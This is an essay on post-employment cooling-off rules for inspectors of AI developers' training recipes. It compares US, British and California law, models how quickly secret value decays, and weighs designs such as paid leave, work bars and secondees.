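The main American law on former officials, 18 U.S.C. 207, mostly restricts contact with the government. A former official may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially, such as the inspection of one developer. The ban lasts two years for matters that were merely under their responsibility during their last year in government. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any matter. A violation can bring a year in prison, or five if it was wilful.

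If an inspector from the American centre read developer A's training recipe on Friday and joined developer B on Monday, Section 207 would stop them from phoning the centre to argue about A's inspection, but not from designing B's rewards that day. The section wouldn't apply to a METR employee who had assessed A under a private agreement.

One part of section 207 comes closer to what an inspection law needs. For a year after leaving government, an official who worked on a trade or treaty negotiation may not use certain restricted information to advise anyone about that negotiation. This covers private advice as well as lobbying. Congress could write the same kind of rule for inspectors who learn training recipes.

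Congress has also generally barred former holders of some intelligence posts from working for a foreign government until at least 30 months after they leave. The law is based on the assumption that a new employer may benefit from what a person knows even if they take no documents. Inspectors who join rival developers raise the same concern.

Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, which form part of civil servants' terms of employment, departments consider whether someone has seen commercially sensitive information about a prospective employer's competitors. For two years after leaving, senior officials must ask permission to take outside jobs. For junior staff the period is normally one year, and they need permission only in certain circumstances, such as when they have seen a competitor's information. The department can approve the job, forbid particular work, or impose a wait of up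 to two years.

These rules apply to the British institute's staff because it is part of a ministry. A specialist who had read Anthropic's training recipe and wanted to join Google DeepMind would have to ask the department first. But the department has little power over someone who ignores its answer. It could sue for breach of contract, and an English court would enforce the restriction only if it was no broader than reasonably necessary.

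In October 2025 the government abolished the advisory committee that vetted the most senior moves, after years of complaints that it could not punish anyone. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on officials. Few of the institute's specialists are senior enough to need the Commission's review, so their own department will usually decide. As at the EMA, the developer has no formal say in the decision.

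### The bar California dropped

California came close to adopting a cooling-off period for AI auditors. As introduced by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in February 2025, AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. An amendment that April also barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) states that both rules were meant to prevent "possible collusion". Their aim was to keep auditors from softening their findings, not to protect the company's secrets.

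The bill stalled in the Senate in August 2025 and was revived a year later with the bar still in it. On 25 August 2026, five days before the final votes, the Senate replaced the bar. According to the enacted text on CalMatters, an individual may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company "while participating in the audit". An auditor could therefore apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

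The old wording bound "an enrolled AI auditor", which the bill defined as a person, partnership or corporation. If a firm had enrolled, its employees could have argued that the 12-month bar applied only to the firm. The enacted rule fixes this by clearly binding each individual who works on the audit, but for a much shorter time.

The published legislative analyses do not explain the change. The Assembly's summary of the Senate's amendments mentions a later start date, an exemption for accountants and new powers of investigation, but not the employment rule. The main opponents did not ask for the change in their public arguments either. BSA's letter of August 2025 does not mention the employment rule, and a coalition that included the trade group TechNet attacked the whistleblower protections instead.

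The drafters may have been bringing the law into line with accountants' professional code. California's Board of Accountancy had warned of overlapping regulation, and the same amendments deemed accountants who follow that code to meet the law's independence rules. The code also concentrates on employment discussions during an engagement. The drafters may equally have worried about recruiting auditors from a small field. No public document confirms either explanation.

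Neither version mentions the audited company's competitors, so an auditor could finish at one developer and start at a competitor the next day. The dropped clause is a useful model because it applied "notwithstanding" section 16600, the California law that voids non-compete agreements. Its drafters evidently saw the conflict and knew that the legislature could override its own rule. One more line would extend such a clause to developers of competing models.

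### Why a contract may not be enough in California

Many inspectors would live and work under California law because most frontier developers are based in or near San Francisco. Section 16600 voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company.

The state's Supreme Court read this strictly in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the audit firm, had promised not to serve clients he had recently worked for until 18 months after he left. The court held the promise void even though he could still work for everyone else. By the same reasoning, a contract that let an inspector join B but kept them off agent training for a year would probably be void. Since 2024, state law has also prohibited employers from putting void non-compete clauses in employees' contracts.

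OpenAI's cooling-off terms may be hard to enforce against individual assessors in California. A promise by their employer is more likely to be enforceable, because the state's courts judge restraints between businesses by whether they are reasonable. METR could probably agree not to send the same researchers to a rival developer for a year, though the agreement would not bind anyone who resigned.

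Some American courts will delay a move even without a non-compete agreement if they think the person could not do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. Lawyers call this inevitable disclosure. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law kept William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager, from taking a job at Quaker for about half a year. Quaker sold competing drinks, and Redmond knew PepsiCo's prices and plans for the coming year. The judges also thought he had not been fully candid about the move.

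California rejected this doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, had left for its competitor Kwikset, knowing the details of Schlage's dealings with the retailer Home Depot. The court reasoned that blocking the move would impose a non-compete agreement that Whyte had never signed. An inspector who remembers A's failed experiments is in much the same position. A might win a delay in Illinois, but in California it would need evidence that the inspector had used the experiments or threatened to.

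Federal law doesn't solve the problem, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not let a judge stop someone from taking a job. A judge can set conditions on the job, but only based on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. Copied files can supply that evidence. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer leaving for OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files. A federal judge in California temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. If an inspector kept to the rules and took no files, A would have no comparable evidence.

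A statute is therefore the safest basis for a cooling-off period in California. Section 16600 applies to contracts, so a state or federal law could impose the wait directly. AB 1405 nearly did this for jobs at the audited company.

### How long the wait should be

Suppose a training secret loses half its value every six months. After a one-year wait, 25% of the value is left, because it has halved twice. After two years, about 6% is left. The share left after *t* months is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/6. Each extra six months protects half as much value as the previous six, but paying someone to wait costs the same.

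The two can be compared using a hypothetical inspector who is about to leave for a rival with knowledge worth $20 million on the last day of access. If there is a 10% chance that the inspector would use it, the expected loss is $2 million. The example also assumes that the public authority pays $400,000 a year during the wait.

| Wait | Value left | Expected loss | Cost of paying the inspector | Total |
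|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| 6 months | 50% | $1 million | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| 12 months | 25% | $500,000 | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| 18 months | 12.5% | $250,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| 24 months | 6.25% | $125,000 | $800,000 | $925,000 |

The total cost is lowest with a cooling-off period of about 17 months, but a one-year period costs only slightly more and would make recruiting inspectors much easier. The best length depends heavily on what the inspector saw. If the expected loss were $200,000, as it might be for an accountant who read only the dates and computing use of training runs, even the first month of paid waiting would cost more than the loss it prevented.

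The best length for the cooling-off period also depends on its cost. If the authority had to pay $1 million a year to attract people who have offers from developers, the best length would fall to about nine months. Quadrupling the half-life from three months to a year only doubles the best length, from about 11 months to about 22.

Nobody has measured how long a training secret stays valuable. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This suggests that a lead fades quickly, but the comparison measures only what models can do, and other developers may have reached the same performance by different methods. The gap is also counted from a model's release, and an inspector might read the training recipe half a year before that.

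Different parts of a training recipe also lose value at different rates. The settings for one model may be useless within months, while a lesson about why a kind of reward fails could stay useful for years. Suppose half the recipe's value has a half-life of three months and the other half has a half-life of two years. About 38% of the value then remains after a one-year cooling-off period and 25% after two years, so a long cooling-off period protects much less than the simple calculation implies.

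Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed such a wait on some of its British staff, using non-compete agreements that lasted up to a year, and kept paying them during that time. DeepMind's researchers know its methods better than any visiting inspector would, so a year looks like a sensible upper limit for most inspectors. The wait should start when the inspector last has access to the recipe. Under a one-year wait, an official who spent the next eight months on unrelated work would have four months left to serve.

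### Designs for a cooling-off period

A fixed wait on full pay is the simplest design, but there are several others.

| Design | Protection against knowledge transfer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Paid leave | Delays any use of the secret | Cost, and skills that go out of date |
| Bar limited to certain work | Delays use in the same field | A rival's meetings are hard to police |
| Career inspectors | Fewer people leave | Each one who does has seen more recipes |
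| Secondees | Most return to an existing job | Their usual employer may work with developers |
| Splitting the recipe | Each person has less to take | Needs more inspectors |

Paid leave protects confidential information only while the leave lasts. The simplest way to arrange it is to keep the inspector on the payroll, because an employer can forbid its staff to work for a competitor while it employs them. Even then, an evaluator in California cannot stop an inspector from resigning partway through the leave, and it probably cannot cancel a deferred bonus if the inspector joins a competitor. The state's Supreme Court rejected this kind of penalty in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), where a company had ended a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a rival.

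A bar on certain work is much less burdensome than a bar on joining a rival. An inspector who had studied A's agent training could join B at once, but would stay away from reward design, practice environments and training plans for a year. Patent courts impose a similar bar on drafting claims. The remaining risk is that the inspector reveals confidential information in a casual remark to a colleague, which limits on their duties can't prevent. But an authority that also inspects B could require B to record which meetings and documents the new employee had access to, and check those records on its next visit.

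Making inspection a long-term career would reduce the number of inspectors who move to developers. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from nuclear safety, where government inspectors work full time at power stations. The United States has dozens of reactors and a permanent agency that employs those inspectors, so they can spend their whole careers in the job. An AI inspectorate would have to offer similar job security and pay well above the current federal scale. Long careers would also concentrate confidential knowledge in individual inspectors. If one left after ten years, the older training recipes they remembered would be worth little, but the latest two or three might belong to different developers.

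Secondees are people on loan from another employer. American agencies can already borrow staff from universities and some non-profits for up to two years at a time, and the main federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to these staff during the loan. Secondees have less need to please a developer because they have jobs to return to. But the authority would have to check what those jobs involve, because a professor might return to a laboratory that B funds.

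Dividing the recipe among several inspectors makes every other design cheaper. In the earlier calculation, the expected loss from an inspector who saw only a third of the recipe's value would be about $670,000, and the optimal paid cooling-off period would fall from 17 months to about seven. That probably overstates the benefit, because part of the recipe's value lies in how its stages fit together, and someone on the team has to understand that.

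A reasonable law would combine these. Inspectors who saw only run dates and computing records would have no waiting period. Specialists who read one part of the training recipe would be barred for a year from similar work at any rival, its suppliers or its investors. The one or two people with access to everything would take up to a year's paid leave before joining a rival in any role.

### The shortage of inspectors

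The strongest objection to cooling-off periods is that few people can do an inspector's work, and the restriction would deter some of them. Someone like Benton, who came to METR from Anthropic, might not have moved if going back meant waiting a year.

A bar on joining A's rivals stops an inspector from working at four of the five frontier developers. If the law also bars jobs at A, to keep inspectors from softening their findings, the inspector temporarily cannot work at any of the five.

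One remedy is to restrict inspectors for longer if they join a rival than if they join the developer they inspected. An inspector who joins the inspected developer takes nothing to a competitor, so the only worry is leniency. A shorter wait could address that, combined with the kind of review the Federal Reserve does of an inspector's work.

Paying people to wait would also cost less than it sounds. Suppose an inspectorate has 20 specialists, five leave each year, and three of those go to rival developers. Paying all three $400,000 for a year's leave would cost $1.2 million a year. That is a lot for the American centre, which has a budget of $10 million, but little for an industry that can give an average employee more than $1.2 million in shares.

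Paid leave will not be enough for everyone. A researcher with an offer worth $1.9 million a year would still lose $1.5 million by spending a year on leave at $400,000, and no public body is likely to make up the difference. The inspecting body could give such researchers a narrow question and a small set of records, so that they need no leave afterwards, or it could use people who have finished their careers in industry.

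Nobody knows how many specialists would refuse the job because of a cooling-off period. The authority could find out fairly cheaply by advertising the same post with a six-month bar and with a one-year bar, and comparing who applies.
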